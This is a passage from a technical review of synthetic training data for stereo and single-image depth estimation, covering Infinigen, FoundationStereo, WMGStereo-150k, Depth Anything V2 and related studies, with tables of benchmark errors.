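Estimating stereo depth is in some ways easier than optical flow, because nothing moves between the two pictures and the search for each match runs along a single row. The tasks are similar, so SceneFlow, for years the usual training set for stereo, looks much like flow data. It consists of FlyingThings3D and two companion sets, Driving and Monkaa. Infinigen, which generates natural landscapes, made it possible to test whether photorealistic scenes would work better.

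### Landscapes and rooms made entirely of code

Infinigen generates every shape and surface with a program, using no outside 3D models or photographs. The ground starts as a function that gives the distance from any point to the terrain, with opposite signs above and below it. Fractal noise, which adds bumps at many scales, and physical simulators shape this function. A standard algorithm, marching cubes, then divides space into cells and places triangles wherever the sign changes. Raistrick and colleagues adapted the algorithm so that cells grow with distance from the camera, which gives far-off hills less detail. An average scene still contains 16 million polygons.

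The program grows trees using random walks and a rule that extends branches into empty space. It builds each animal from a branching plan of body parts with random proportions, then joins the parts and covers them with skin. Each material sets a surface's colour and shine and displaces its points to give it relief. The program scatters plants with a minimum spacing and follows simple rules, such as putting cacti in deserts and fewer trees on mountains. It places the camera at about the height of a person or an animal and keeps whichever of ten random views has the greatest variation in depth.

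In 2023, Raistrick and colleagues trained RAFT-Stereo, a stereo version of the RAFT flow network, on 30,000 of these image pairs and tested it on Middlebury, a benchmark of cluttered rooms. Its estimates were off by more than 3 pixels over 29.7% of the image area, compared with 25.0% after training on SceneFlow. On the one picture of a plant, training on the landscapes gave the lowest error of the eight training sets, 35.2% compared with 41.3% for SceneFlow. On a picture of shelves, the error was 55.1% with the landscapes and 39.1% with SceneFlow.

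Raistrick and colleagues attribute this to nature having few flat or plain surfaces, while rooms are full of them. Better rendering would not close this gap in content. The choice of test also put the landscapes at a disadvantage. No benchmark of real natural scenes with measured depth existed, partly because leaves and animals move during a laser scan.

Raistrick, Mei and colleagues (2024) supplied much of the missing content with Infinigen Indoors, which adds programs for furniture, appliances, architectural elements and everyday objects. *RoomCraft* (2025), which proposes a rival layout method, reports that the Infinigen Indoors solver often produces the wrong number of items because it leaves conflicts over space unresolved. This is a serious fault for anyone who wants a particular room, but it probably matters less for training data.

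### Changing one ingredient at a time

In *What Makes Good Synthetic Training Data for Zero-Shot Stereo Matching?* (2025), Yan, Raistrick and Deng ran ablations on stereo data generated with Infinigen. Their basic scene is a furnished room from Infinigen Indoors with extra objects floating at random positions. For each setting, they generated 5,000 image pairs, trained a new RAFT-Stereo network for 75,000 steps and tested it zero-shot on real images.

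Middlebury has indoor scenes, ETH3D has greyscale indoor and outdoor pictures, KITTI has streets, and Booster focuses on shiny and transparent objects. The table below gives the percentage of pixels with an error above the benchmark's usual threshold, which is 1 pixel for ETH3D, 3 for KITTI and 2 for the others. The first row is the setting Yan and colleagues chose, and each other row changes one part of it.

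| Training scenes | Middlebury 2014 (half resolution) | ETH3D | KITTI 2015 | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen setting: furnished room, 10 to 30 floating objects | 6.60 | 3.92 | 5.11 | 10.60 |
| No floating objects | 12.52 | 4.47 | 6.19 | 16.40 |
| 0 to 10 floating objects | 7.78 | 3.62 | 6.09 | 12.21 |
| No furniture | 8.35 | 4.39 | 6.28 | 12.72 |
| Floating chairs only | 5.29 | 3.64 | 7.02 | 11.22 |
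| Floating bushes only | 6.04 | 3.13 | 5.42 | 12.19 |
| No materials | 9.02 | 3.48 | 6.07 | 14.07 |
| One matt material | 7.21 | 2.77 | 5.41 | 12.73 |
| Metal and glass only | 8.37 | 4.95 | 4.97 | 9.80 |
| Baseline of 4 to 10 cm (chosen: 4 to 40 cm) | 9.60 | 2.89 | 6.64 | 17.03 |
| Baseline of 20 to 30 cm | 7.01 | 14.05 | 5.37 | 8.96 |
| Realistic lighting only | 6.91 | 3.81 | 5.45 | 10.45 |

Adding floating objects nearly halved the error on Middlebury, a dataset of real rooms where nothing floats. Without them, the realistically furnished rooms were about as poor a training set as Infinigen's landscapes, which gave an error of 12.27 in the same set-up. Yan and colleagues conclude that fully realistic scenes have too little geometric variety to be efficient training data. A real chair nearly always stands upright on the floor, while a floating one can show its underside at any height and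 distance. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of floating from the effect of having more objects, so piling the same number of extra objects on tables and shelves might also have helped.

Removing the furniture, so that the objects floated in an empty room, raised the error on every benchmark. This qualifies Mayer and colleagues' conclusion that "realism is overrated", which they drew mostly from flat cut-outs. A sensible layout seems to help, but less than the floating objects do. Some of the furniture's benefit may come from filling the room rather than from where it stands.

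Yan and colleagues also tried scenes with no room, just 200 objects in front of a sky. The error rose to 9.90 on Middlebury and 9.13 on KITTI 2015. It fell to 3.40 on ETH3D, probably because the objects were at least 5 metres away and so had small disparities, as ETH3D's scenes do. An equal mixture of furnished rooms with floating objects, objects against the sky, and natural landscapes worked better than any one of them on every benchmark except KITTI 2015, where it tied with the rooms. The mixture's error on ETH3D was 2.51. The landscapes do badly alone but may help in a mixture, though no run tested the mixture without them.

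### Settings that help one test and hurt another

Using only chairs as floating objects gave the lowest Middlebury error in the table but one of the highest KITTI errors. Bushes improved results on ETH3D, which includes more vegetation, and worsened them on Booster. Yan and colleagues think these results reflect what each benchmark contains. They kept all the object types because the full set was the most robust across benchmarks, although a narrower set usually did better on any single one.

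Materials show the same trade-off, for a clearer reason. Stereo matching relies on a point looking alike from both cameras, but a reflection in polished metal shifts with the viewpoint, and glass shows whatever is behind it. Compared with training on the full range of materials, training on metal and glass alone lowered the error on Booster but raised it on ETH3D and Middlebury. Training on one matt material, such as wood, lowered the error on ETH3D but raised it on Booster.

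To find the worst cases, Yan and colleagues rendered another 1,000 images and averaged a trained network's errors for each type of object and each material, using the generator's labels for every pixel. Eight of the ten worst materials were kinds of glass or metal, often completely transparent or reflective. The researchers removed these from the final generator, along with cacti and sea urchins, which have very thin needles, and racks with tiny holes. They deleted the panes from outside windows instead of making them opaque, which would have ruined the lighting.

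The final scenes are less realistic as a result, because real rooms have windows and mirrors. Yan and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that current networks cannot learn such surfaces without losing accuracy on ordinary ones. They suggest that a solution may require changing the network and the data together. The earlier dataset of glass bowls and lids took the opposite approach because its purpose was to measure depth through glass.

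The range of baselines produced some of the largest differences in the study. Since d = fB/Z, moving the cameras from 4 to 40 centimetres apart multiplies every disparity in the room by ten. Training only on baselines of 20 to 30 centimetres provides few small disparities, and the network's error on ETH3D more than tripled. Baselines of 4 to 10 centimetres provide few large disparities, and the network trained on them had an error of 32.47 on Middlebury at full resolution, where every disparity is twice as large as at half resolution. The wide range gave an error of 9.19 there. Fixing this lack of coverage only requires changing the range of one random number in the generator. However, the 4 to 10 centimetre range gave a lower error on ETH3D than the wide range did.

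Lighting mattered much less. The chosen setting adds up to five random lamps, sometimes removes the ceiling and sometimes dims or recolours the lights. Compared with realistic lighting, it raised or lowered the errors in the table by at most 0.34 percentage points. This agrees with what Mayer and colleagues found for flow, but Yan and colleagues point out that the benchmarks may not vary enough in lighting to reveal a benefit. They kept the random lights in case lighting varies more in photographs outside the benchmarks.

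### Cheaper rooms and grainier pictures

Infinigen's solver took about 51 minutes to furnish a room realistically on four processors. Yan and colleagues cut the solver from 550 steps to 60 and let it only add furniture, not move or remove it. These changes reduced the average time to 13 minutes but made the layouts less realistic.

With 5,000 stereo pairs of each kind, training on the carefully furnished rooms gave lower errors on Middlebury (6.15 against 6.60) and ETH3D (3.19 against 3.92), but a higher error on KITTI 2015 (6.29 against 5.11). Yan and colleagues suggest that regular, realistic rooms help on tests that resemble them and hurt on others.

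The result changes when the two methods are given equal computing time instead of equal numbers of images. Simpler arrangement and faster rendering together made data generation six times as fast, so the researchers generated 30,000 pairs in the time needed for 5,000 pairs from carefully arranged rooms. With the larger set, the error on Middlebury fell to 5.63, compared with 6.15 for the carefully arranged rooms, and errors on ETH3D and both editions of KITTI were also lower. The carefully arranged rooms stayed slightly ahead only on Middlebury's 2021 scenes, at 9.76 against 9.88. On this evidence, it is better to use computing time to generate more rooms than to arrange them more carefully. The comparison may somewhat overstate the benefit of simpler arrangement, because the solver alone became only about four times as fast and the rest of the sixfold speedup came from rendering.

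Going from 5,000 to 30,000 low-compute pairs raised the KITTI 2015 error from 5.11 to 5.45. There is no obvious reason why more data of the same kind should do harm, so this increase gives a rough idea of how much the results vary by chance. Yan and colleagues report a single result for each setting, so it's safest not to read much into differences of a few tenths of a point, but the effects of floating objects and baseline are far larger.

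The other saving was in ray tracing, which computes each pixel by following random paths of light. Using fewer paths is faster but makes the image grainy. Cutting the number from 8,192 to 1,024 per pixel raised the Middlebury error from 6.09 to 6.90, and running a denoising program on the grainy images lowered it to 6.60. Each image then took 27 seconds.

The results on KITTI were strange. The error was 10.69 with the most light paths, 8.60 with fewer and 5.11 after denoising. Yan and colleagues suggest that grain in the training images prepares the network for KITTI's noisier camera. This would explain why fewer paths helped, but it fits poorly with the result for the denoised images, which had the least visible grain and gave the lowest error.

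Stereo datasets often come from video, in which neighbouring frames are nearly the same. Stereo matching needs only two simultaneous views, so Yan and colleagues placed 20 separate camera pairs in each room and rearranged each collection of objects against the sky 200 times.

### FoundationStereo and its filter

Wen, Trepte and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA separately arrived at a similar mixture of structured and random arrangements. In *FoundationStereo* (2025), they trained a large stereo network partly on a new dataset of a million rendered image pairs. Unlike Infinigen, their generator arranges ready-made content. It has more than 5,000 objects from artists and 3D scans, and 12 large settings such as a warehouse, a hospital and a grocery store.

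Some scenes are chaotic, with many objects flying in front of a plain background with random lighting and textures. In the more realistic scenes, the program drops objects into one of the 12 settings and simulates physics for between a quarter of a second and two seconds, so some objects have come to rest by the end and others are still falling. The objects and camera angle depend on whether the scene imitates driving, moving through a building or handling things at close range. Baseline and focal length vary randomly in all scenes. Rendering took ten days on 48 graphics processors, or about 41 seconds per pair on one processor.

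Random generation sometimes produces a pair with no clear answer, such as a wall of repeating tiles or a mirror that fills the view. To remove these, Wen and colleagues trained a first version of the network and ran it on its own training set. Whenever its error exceeded 2 pixels on over 60% of a pair, they replaced that pair with a newly generated one. They ran this cycle of training and replacement twice. The filter lowered the error on Middlebury from 1.27% to 1.15% without changing the size of the dataset.

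That gain is small, and the rule may discard pairs that are hard but solvable, because it measures what the network finds difficult. Wen and colleagues also list the small number of transparent objects in their data as a limitation.

The dataset as a whole made a much bigger difference. Adding it to the existing public datasets cut the error on Middlebury from 2.34% to 1.15%. In smaller runs on 100,000 pairs, the paper's three changes to the network together cut the error from 2.48% to 1.97%. The model's accuracy can't be attributed to rendered scenes alone, because one of those changes uses features from Depth Anything V2, a model that estimates depth from a single photograph and learned partly from real images. The public datasets also include 2,000 real stereo pairs.

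### The datasets side by side

Using their best settings, Yan and colleagues built WMGStereo-150k, which contains 163,396 pairs. About 72,000 show furnished rooms with floating objects, 70,000 show objects against the sky, and 21,000 show landscapes. Each room supplied 20 pairs, so the first group comes from about 3,600 rooms. Many machines shared the work, which was equivalent to 70 days of scene building on one four-processor machine and 120 days of rendering on one graphics card. Without the time savings, scene building would have taken 275 days and rendering 900.

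To compare the datasets fairly, the researchers trained the same existing network, DLNR, on each one separately. CREStereo consists largely of floating objects, rendered better than those in SceneFlow, while TartanAir and IRS use realistic scenes that artists built by hand.

| Training data for DLNR | Pairs | Middlebury 2014 (half resolution) | ETH3D | KITTI 2015 | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
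| SceneFlow | 40,000 | 6.20 | 23.12 | 15.74 | 18.17 |
| CREStereo | 200,000 | 11.53 | 5.18 | 5.90 | 14.61 |
| TartanAir | 306,000 | 7.27 | 4.35 | 5.33 | 18.14 |
| IRS | 103,000 | 6.13 | 3.91 | 5.60 | 10.32 |
| FoundationStereo data | 1,000,000 | 3.27 | 2.13 | 4.18 | 7.51 |
| WMGStereo-150k | 163,396 | 3.76 | 2.50 | 4.54 | 9.09 |
| The last two together | about 1,160,000 | 3.24 | 2.08 | 4.26 | 7.42 |

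Training on either of the two datasets that combine realistic scenes with floating objects gives much lower errors than training on any of the four older ones. SceneFlow does fairly well on Middlebury but very badly on ETH3D and KITTI, a weakness that would not have shown up in tests on indoor images alone. Training on the four older sets together, about 600,000 pairs, gave an error of 5.21 on Middlebury, still well above the 3.76 from WMGStereo-150k. Two other networks also did better on Middlebury, KITTI and Booster with WMGStereo-150k than with the combined older sets, but slightly worse on ETH3D.

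Of the two newest datasets, FoundationStereo's gave lower errors on all four benchmarks in the table, but WMGStereo-150k, with a sixth as many pairs, gave lower errors on full-resolution Middlebury, Middlebury 2021 and KITTI 2012. Combining them brought only small gains over the better of the two, perhaps because they have much in common. The network also makes a large difference. The complete FoundationStereo model, which is much larger than the models Yan and colleagues retrained, has a Middlebury error of 1.10%, compared with 3.61% for the best of those.

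The most striking claim is that training on 500 randomly chosen pairs from WMGStereo-150k gave a lower average disparity error on Middlebury than training on 100,000 pairs from CREStereo. Adding more pairs stopped helping at around 1,000 for SceneFlow and around 10,000 for CREStereo, but still helped beyond 100,000 for WMGStereo-150k. The Middlebury comparison is accurate but chosen to impress, since CREStereo has the highest error on that benchmark of any dataset in the table. CREStereo did much better than SceneFlow on ETH3D and KITTI.

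A further problem is that Yan and colleagues chose their settings using scores on the same benchmarks they later used to compare datasets. This gives WMGStereo-150k an advantage on those benchmarks that is not evidence of better results on other images. To check, they tested on 200 pairs from DrivingStereo, a set of real street scenes they had not used to choose the settings. With WMGStereo-150k, 1.89% of pixels were wrong by more than 3 pixels, compared with 2.59% for FoundationStereo's data and 2.40% for TartanAir, the best of the older sets. WMGStereo-150k also gave the lowest error on Middlebury scenes they had set aside, 12.61% against 14.23% for FoundationStereo's data. These scenes come from the same benchmark as some of the tuning images, so DrivingStereo is the more independent test, though a small one.

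The study of ingredients was narrower in scope than the finished dataset, using one network, short training and only 5,000 pairs per setting. Yan and colleagues consider these runs representative of larger ones, but the best balance between furniture and floating objects could still shift as the dataset grows. Because the study changed one ingredient at a time, it also couldn't measure how ingredients interact. Its findings may not apply to estimating depth from a single photograph.

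### Faster rooms and generators written by language models

If less realistic rooms are good enough, a simpler program might build them. *ProcFunc* (Raistrick, Kayan and colleagues, 2026) presents a Python library for writing 3D generators and a new room generator built with it. The generator lines objects up against each other, checks for collisions and tries again where necessary, instead of using a solver to rearrange the furniture repeatedly. It builds a stereo scene in 0.41 minutes on average, compared with 13 minutes for the shortened solver.

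Most of the variety comes from combining materials freely. The program can make bricks or tiles out of any base material, then add paint, cracks, dirt or scratches. Raistrick and colleagues calculate that this raises the random choice in each material from 81 to 134 bits. They say they checked, as far as they could, that these choices make a visible difference.

They generated 50,000 stereo pairs, adding floating objects and leaving out reflective materials as Yan and colleagues had advised, and trained RAFT-Stereo on them for 75,000 steps. The error on Middlebury was 6.86%, compared with 5.93% for FoundationStereo's million pairs and 9.27% for SceneFlow. On ETH3D, KITTI 2015 and Booster, the new rooms gave slightly lower errors than FoundationStereo's data. The short training may have put FoundationStereo's data at a disadvantage, because a network needs longer to get through a larger dataset.

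Each of these simple rooms may be less useful for training than one from the older generator. Yan and colleagues had reached 6.60% on Middlebury with the same network, the same number of steps and a tenth as many pairs, although small differences in set-up could account for the gap. Building rooms 31 times as fast also doesn't make the whole dataset 31 times as fast to produce, because rendering already took most of the time. In the timing tests for ProcFunc, each additional view of a furnished room took about 8 seconds to render, compared with 3 for Infinigen Indoors, because ProcFunc's layered materials need more computation.

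All of this is still limited to the kinds of objects that someone has programmed. *HABI-12K* (Wu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) avoids that limit by using mainly interiors created by professional designers. More than half of its 12,081 scenes show commercial or public places such as hotels, restaurants and offices.

Another way round this limit is to have language models write the generators. When Raistrick and colleagues asked two models to create materials from scratch, the models' code crashed less often when written for ProcFunc than for Infinigen. The share of failed steps was 30% with Infinigen and 5% with ProcFunc for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 45% and 21% for GPT-5.2. ProcFunc code fails less because the library's commands are simpler. Each does one thing and depends on no hidden settings.

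*InfiniDream* (Huang, Chien and colleagues, October 2026) goes further and has a model, Claude Opus 4.8, extend Infinigen itself. Given a description of an object, the system finds the most similar existing generator and marks which parts of its code the model may change. The model plans and writes the edits, looks at the rendered result and revises the code up to six times. It adjusts the ranges of the random parameters instead of fixing their values, so the new program can still produce many versions of the object.

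The restrictions on editing helped. On 25 animals and plants, the full system scored 0.494 on a measure of similarity to reference pictures, while the same model with free access to all of Infinigen's code scored 0.387. In a separate study, 30 participants preferred InfiniDream's objects to those of competing methods 77.5% of the time. But resemblance and human preference do not measure training value, as the floating chairs show, and Huang and colleagues did not train a perception model on the generated objects. They also leave indoor scenes, the most useful single type in the stereo experiments, to future work.

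## Depth from a single photograph: where synthetic scenes run out

A single photograph does not determine how far away anything is, since a toy car close up can look the same as a real one far away. A camera with a focal length of f pixels shows a point at sideways position X and depth Z at image position x = fX/Z, so doubling both X and Z leaves x unchanged. Stereo avoids this ambiguity because the distance between the cameras is known.

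To estimate depth from a single picture, a model needs prior knowledge of what the world contains. Suppose it has learned that adults are about 1.7 metres tall. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, it would place a figure 170 pixels tall at 1,000 × 1.7 / 170 = 10 metres away. If the figure is actually a child 1.2 metres tall, the true distance is about 7 metres.

Many models avoid part of the problem by predicting only relative depth, without the overall scale. Before scoring such a model, the tester picks the scale and shift that bring its predictions closest to the measurements. The tester makes no such adjustment for models that predict metric depth, in metres. The errors below are average relative errors, so predicting 9 metres for a surface at 10 metres counts as 10%.

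### Artist-made rooms and five virtual districts

Most synthetic images in this field show scenes that artists built by hand. *Hypersim* (2020) has 77,400 images of 461 indoor scenes. Virtual KITTI, the usual dataset for street scenes, has 21,260 video frames, but *Iris* (2024) notes that they show only five virtual urban environments under different weather and camera conditions.

Results from these hand-built sets apply only partly to procedural generation. A procedural generator also gives exact labels, so findings about label quality should carry over. It could produce far more than 461 rooms, but like the hand-built sets, it will lack crowds and clouds unless someone programs them.

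### Why Depth Anything V2 gave up real labels

Early networks for estimating depth from a single photograph did poorly in places unlike those they had trained on, according to *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (2026). The usual solution was to collect more labelled photographs, and one model used 16 million. *Depth Anything V2* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2024) instead dropped the 1.5 million labelled photographs used for V1 and took its labels from 595,000 synthetic images.

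Depth Anything V2 replaced V1's labelled real photographs with synthetic images, mainly because the real labels were often wrong. Depth sensors misread glass, stereo software fails on blank or repetitive surfaces, and software that reconstructs a scene from many photographs fails when something moves. Real labels also miss thin structures such as chair legs and leaves. On a public test of transparent surfaces, V1 placed 53.5% of pixels within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth, while V2 placed 83.6%. Neither had trained on images from the test. V2 also made other changes, but the new labels are the most likely cause of the improvement because the old ones were unreliable on glass.

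The predictions lost much of their fine detail when Yang and colleagues added a few real labels to the synthetic training data. These labels came from HRWSI, V1's best source of real labels, a collection of photographs with coarse depth maps computed from stereo pairs. HRWSI made up only 5% of the total images. The evidence for the lost detail is a set of example pictures, with no measurement, but a second trial supports it. An extra training term that rewards sharp depth edges brought no clear benefit with real labels, but with synthetic labels the predictions grew steadily sharper as the term's weight increased.

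### Too clean, too orderly and short of people

Yang and colleagues also describe two weaknesses of synthetic images. The colours are too clean and the layouts too orderly to pass for photographs, so the images differ from real ones in both appearance and content. The images show only a few kinds of scene, such as living rooms and streets.

To measure the effect, the researchers trained depth models on synthetic images alone, starting from several pretrained encoders. An encoder is the part of a network that turns an image into features, and a pretrained one has already learned from a large collection of other images (142 million for the DINOv2 encoders). The table shows the error on two sets of real images, street scenes from KITTI and indoor rooms from NYUv2.

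| Encoder, with depth training on synthetic images only | KITTI | NYUv2 |
|---|---|---|
| SynCLR, large | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| BEiT, large | 14.9% | 6.8% |
| SAM, large | 10.4% | 18.6% |
| DINOv2, small | 10.4% | 8.4% |
| DINOv2, base | 9.4% | 6.2% |
| DINOv2, large | 8.1% | 4.8% |
| DINOv2, giant | 7.5% | 4.4% |
| DINOv2, giant, variant with "registers" | 8.4% | 6.1% |

Judging by example pictures, Yang and colleagues considered only the giant DINOv2 encoder satisfactory, but the large version is close behind in measured accuracy. Size explains only part of the differences between encoders. The small DINOv2 encoder matches the large SAM encoder on street scenes and easily beats it indoors, and a modest change to the giant encoder's design removes much of its advantage.

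Even the giant encoder failed on content that the synthetic images barely included. It placed clouds much too near and gave a person's head a different depth from the body. Reweighting living-room scenes cannot fix these errors because they come from poor coverage.

Resemblance between the training and test images mattered less than one might expect. A model with the large encoder had an error of 10.2% on KITTI after training on Virtual KITTI alone, and 8.6% after training on Hypersim, which has no streets. In optical flow, though, a small imitation of KITTI's streets had given the lowest error on KITTI. Virtual KITTI's five environments may supply enough examples of how a street moves past a car but too few of the sizes of objects. The number of images can't explain the ranking, because TartanAir has five times as many as the researchers took from Hypersim and gave a higher error, 9.4%.

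### Pseudo-labels for 62 million photographs

Building graphics for every kind of real scene was impractical, so Yang and colleagues added photographs without using any measured depth. They first trained a teacher model, with the giant encoder, on the 595,000 synthetic images, going through the set about 17 times. The teacher then predicted depth for 62 million photographs from eight public collections of streets, landmarks, rooms and everyday objects. They trained student models of four sizes only on these predictions, called pseudo-labels. During training, they ignored the 10% of each photograph where the student and the pseudo-label differed most, because the label is more likely to be wrong there.

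Small models gained the most. Training on pseudo-labelled photographs instead of synthetic images cut the small model's error from 10.4% to 7.8% on KITTI and from 8.4% to 5.3% on NYUv2. The large model's error fell from 8.1% to 7.4% on KITTI and from 4.8% to 4.5% on NYUv2. Adding the synthetic images back to the small model's training made its results on both tests slightly worse.

The clearest evidence for the pseudo-labels comes from an experiment that changed only the labels. Yang and colleagues trained one model on photographs from DIML with the dataset's own depth labels, and another on the same photographs with the teacher's predictions. The error on NYUv2 was 7.4% with the original labels and 6.2% with the pseudo-labels. Accuracy also rose from 80.2% to 89.7% on DA-2K, a test they had built in which a model must tell which of two marked points in a photograph is closer.

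The photographs seem to help with both appearance and content. Adding only pictures of rooms cut the small model's error on KITTI's street scenes from 10.4% to 9.3%, so some of the benefit probably comes from learning what photographs look like. Variety helped only on some tests. With the same number of training steps, using all eight collections instead of a single collection of 11 million photographs lowered the error on NYUv2 (from 7.3% to 5.4%) and KITTI (from 9.0% to 8.5%), but not on two other real benchmarks, ETH3D and DIODE.

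On the standard benchmarks, V2 scored about the same as V1. Yang and colleagues blame errors in the benchmarks' own labels, which miss mirrors and thin structures just as the old training labels did. On DA-2K, where people checked every answer, the large V2 model was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 88.5% for V1.

### What a teacher can pass on

A student with the same giant encoder as its teacher has the same error as the teacher on both KITTI (7.5%) and NYUv2 (4.4%). By these measures, the photographs mainly help smaller models catch up with the teacher. But Yang and colleagues show examples in which the added photographs correct the depth of clouds and heads, and such corrections may barely affect scores on benchmarks like these.

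As in point tracking, the student learns the mistakes that the teacher makes every time, while those that vary from one example to the next partly cancel out. Discarding the 10% of each image where the student disagrees most with the label offers little protection, because the student no longer disagrees once it has learned the mistake.

A dataset designer's choices can spread in the same way. *Back2Color* (2024) compared two synthetic street-scene datasets that label the depth of car windows differently. Models trained on SHIFT predicted the depth of what lay behind the glass, while those trained on Virtual KITTI 2 predicted a flat pane. A teacher trained on either dataset would probably repeat that dataset's convention in every photograph it labelled.

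Absolute size is a more serious problem. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *MoGe-2* that relying on synthetic labels produces sharp edges but less accurate geometry. They trained the same model with three sets of labels and averaged the results over up to ten test datasets.

| Training labels | Metric depth error | Relative depth error | Local shape error | Edge sharpness (higher is better) |
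|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic only | 21.7% | 7.25% | 6.42% | 13.3 |
| Synthetic and raw real | 15.8% | 6.63% | 6.37% | 10.3 |
| Synthetic and cleaned real | 16.5% | 6.53% | 6.26% | 12.5 |

As expected from the geometry of a single image, leaving out real labels most harmed metric depth, which depends on knowing how large things are, and barely harmed local shape. The experiment doesn't directly test Depth Anything V2, because the synthetic-only model was trained without pseudo-labelled photographs.

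To clean the real labels, Wang and colleagues used another model trained only on synthetic images. Within small regions of a photograph, they aligned the measured points with that model's predictions and threw out measurements that still lay too far from them. They then filled the holes by copying the predicted changes in log depth, while keeping the measured values around the edge. Since log(kZ) = log k + log Z, predicting depth Z at the wrong overall scale k adds only a constant and leaves these changes unaffected. The filled areas therefore take their shape from the model and their scale from the real measurements.

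### Depth models in 2025 and 2026

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Anything 3*, kept a teacher trained only on synthetic data but widened its training from five datasets to twenty, adding cities, gardens and large collections of single objects. They also tied its pseudo-labels to real measurements where these existed. If D̃ is the teacher's relative depth and D the measured depth at the few points p that have one, the method finds the scale s and shift t that minimise

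Σ (s · D̃(p) + t − D(p))²

while ignoring outlying measurements. Suppose the teacher predicts 1, 2 and 3 for three points, and a laser measures 2.5 metres at the first and 4.5 at the second. Then s = 2 and t = 0.5, and the third point gets a label of 6.5 metres. This can correct the teacher's overall scale, but not an error in the shape of something the laser missed.

The benefit of the teacher's labels depended on the test. In a version of the model that combines several views, they raised the reconstruction score on HiRoom from 16.0 to 47.0, but HiRoom is itself rendered. On real scenes, they improved reconstruction on two benchmarks and worsened it on two others. For metric depth from one photograph, they raised the error from 6.7% to 8.6% on KITTI and from 6.6% to 7.3% on NYUv2, although the depth maps looked sharper. Some of the real training images for the metric model were stereo pairs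 that Lin and colleagues labelled with FoundationStereo, so the flying objects used in stereo training also contribute indirectly to depth from single photographs.

Other developers disagree about how much real data to use. *MoGe-3* (2026) still trains on a mixture of synthetic and real datasets. *EfficientDepth* (2025) uses synthetic images for fine detail and relies mostly on pseudo-labelled photographs to adapt the model to real images. Its synthetic data includes football and basketball scenes from the video games FIFA and NBA 2K, which add some of the people missing from Hypersim.

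*PointDiT* (2026) trains only on synthetic data, first on 5.36 million indoor images and then on a mixture of 11 datasets that adds outdoor scenes and finer geometry. *Pixel-Perfect Visual Geometry Estimation* (2026) also trains its depth model only on synthetic datasets, and reports lower errors than other generative depth models on five real benchmarks.

Procedural generation can also add variety to hand-built scenes. *Sharp Monocular View Synthesis in Less Than a Second* (2025) uses a program to add detailed human figures and randomly placed thin, transparent and reflective objects to more than 7,000 artist-made environments, producing about 700,000 different scenes. The model shows a photographed scene from a new viewpoint, so its results don't directly measure the effect on depth estimation.

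### Rendering, coverage or a stronger encoder

Lin and colleagues ran the best test of wider coverage. Using the same large encoder, they replaced V2's synthetic datasets with a broader collection, and the average error over five real benchmarks fell from 8.7% to 7.9%. The new collection also differs in size and rendering, so the wider range of scenes may not account for the whole gain.

The effect of better rendering remains unclear. *Marigold* (2025), which adapts an image generator using Hypersim and Virtual KITTI, reports better results from data that are both more diverse and more photorealistic, but it doesn't separate the two effects. It also reports that adding a dataset from a different domain improved results on the original domain, which suggests that variety matters. Rendering the same scenes at two levels of quality would isolate the effect of rendering, but none of these studies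 did that.

One experiment suggests that the objects in procedural training scenes may not need to be recognisable. *MegaSynth* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) generated 700,000 room-like scenes from cubes, spheres, cylinders and cones with random textures. Further training on these scenes cut the error of a Depth Anything V2 model from 21.3% to 15.8%. However, the test images came from Hypersim, a rendered dataset that was also used to train V2's teacher model. The result therefore doesn't show that meaningless shapes help with real photographs, where recognising objects gives important clues to their size.

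Changing the encoder had the largest measured effect, with errors on KITTI ranging from 27.8% to 7.5% for the same synthetic data. The differences among strong encoders are smaller. *DINOv3* (2025) trained a depth model on V2's synthetic images using a newer encoder of 7 billion parameters, which stayed fixed during training. Its error was 7.3% on KITTI and 4.3% on NYUv2, against 7.5% and 4.4% for V2's giant model. On ETH3D the error fell from 13.1% to 5.4%, but the training also used higher resolution and a larger output network. *BRIDGE* (2025), whose training data include images from a generative AI model, reached 4.5% on ETH3D with the small DINOv2 encoder, so a low error there doesn't require a bigger encoder.

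Image generators offer another source of knowledge about the real world. In *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026) further trained Google's Nano Banana Pro to draw depth maps, using depth labels only from rendered scenes. The resulting model, Vision Banana, represents a distance of d metres as the colour at position 1 − (1 + d/10)⁻² on a fixed path from black to white. The first 10 metres take up three quarters of the path, so nearby distances are easier to tell apart than faraway ones.

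Vision Banana placed an average of 92.9% of pixels within a factor of 1.25 of the true metric depth across four real benchmarks, compared with 91.8% for Depth Anything 3. Gabeur and colleagues attribute this partly to knowledge of object sizes from the generator's original training. If they are right, rendered scenes can be enough to teach a model the output format and precise geometry once it has learned real sizes elsewhere. That knowledge was still uneven, since Vision Banana scored 64.3% on nuScenes, a set of driving scenes, against 84.0% for UniK3D, a specialist depth model.

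Large generators can also be slow. In *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?* (2026), the image-editing model Qwen-Edit processed 1.5 images a minute, while the large version of Depth Anything V2 processed 828. Qwen-Edit's error was lower on KITTI (8.9% against 10.3%) but higher on NYUv2 (5.6% against 4.5%).

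## Deliberately unrealistic images: objects on a table and brain scans

Most of the scenes described so far imitate reality in some respect, with photographic textures, plausible lighting or sensibly placed furniture. Domain randomization gives up on realistic appearance and varies colours, lights and other settings wildly from one training image to the next, so that a model learns to ignore them. Two experiments used very unrealistic images of this kind. One taught networks to find small objects on a table for a robot, and the other a network to outline the parts of the brain in medical scans.

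### Finding a block on a table

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks to locate an object from a single webcam picture. Each network outputs the coordinates (x, y, z) of the object's centre, and training minimises the squared distance to the true position. They trained a separate network for each object, so the object's size and shape never varied, and they fixed the height of the table. This removes most of the ambiguity that makes depth hard to estimate from a single photograph, so in effect the network only has to work out where on the table the object stands.

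The training images came from the built-in renderer of MuJoCo, a physics simulator for robotics, which is not designed to be photorealistic. For every image, the program chose new textures for the objects, table, floor, background and robot. Each texture was a single random colour, a gradient between two colours or a two-colour checkerboard. The program also varied the number, positions and directions of the lights, and the highlights they produced. It put up to ten other objects on the table as distractors and added random noise to the image.

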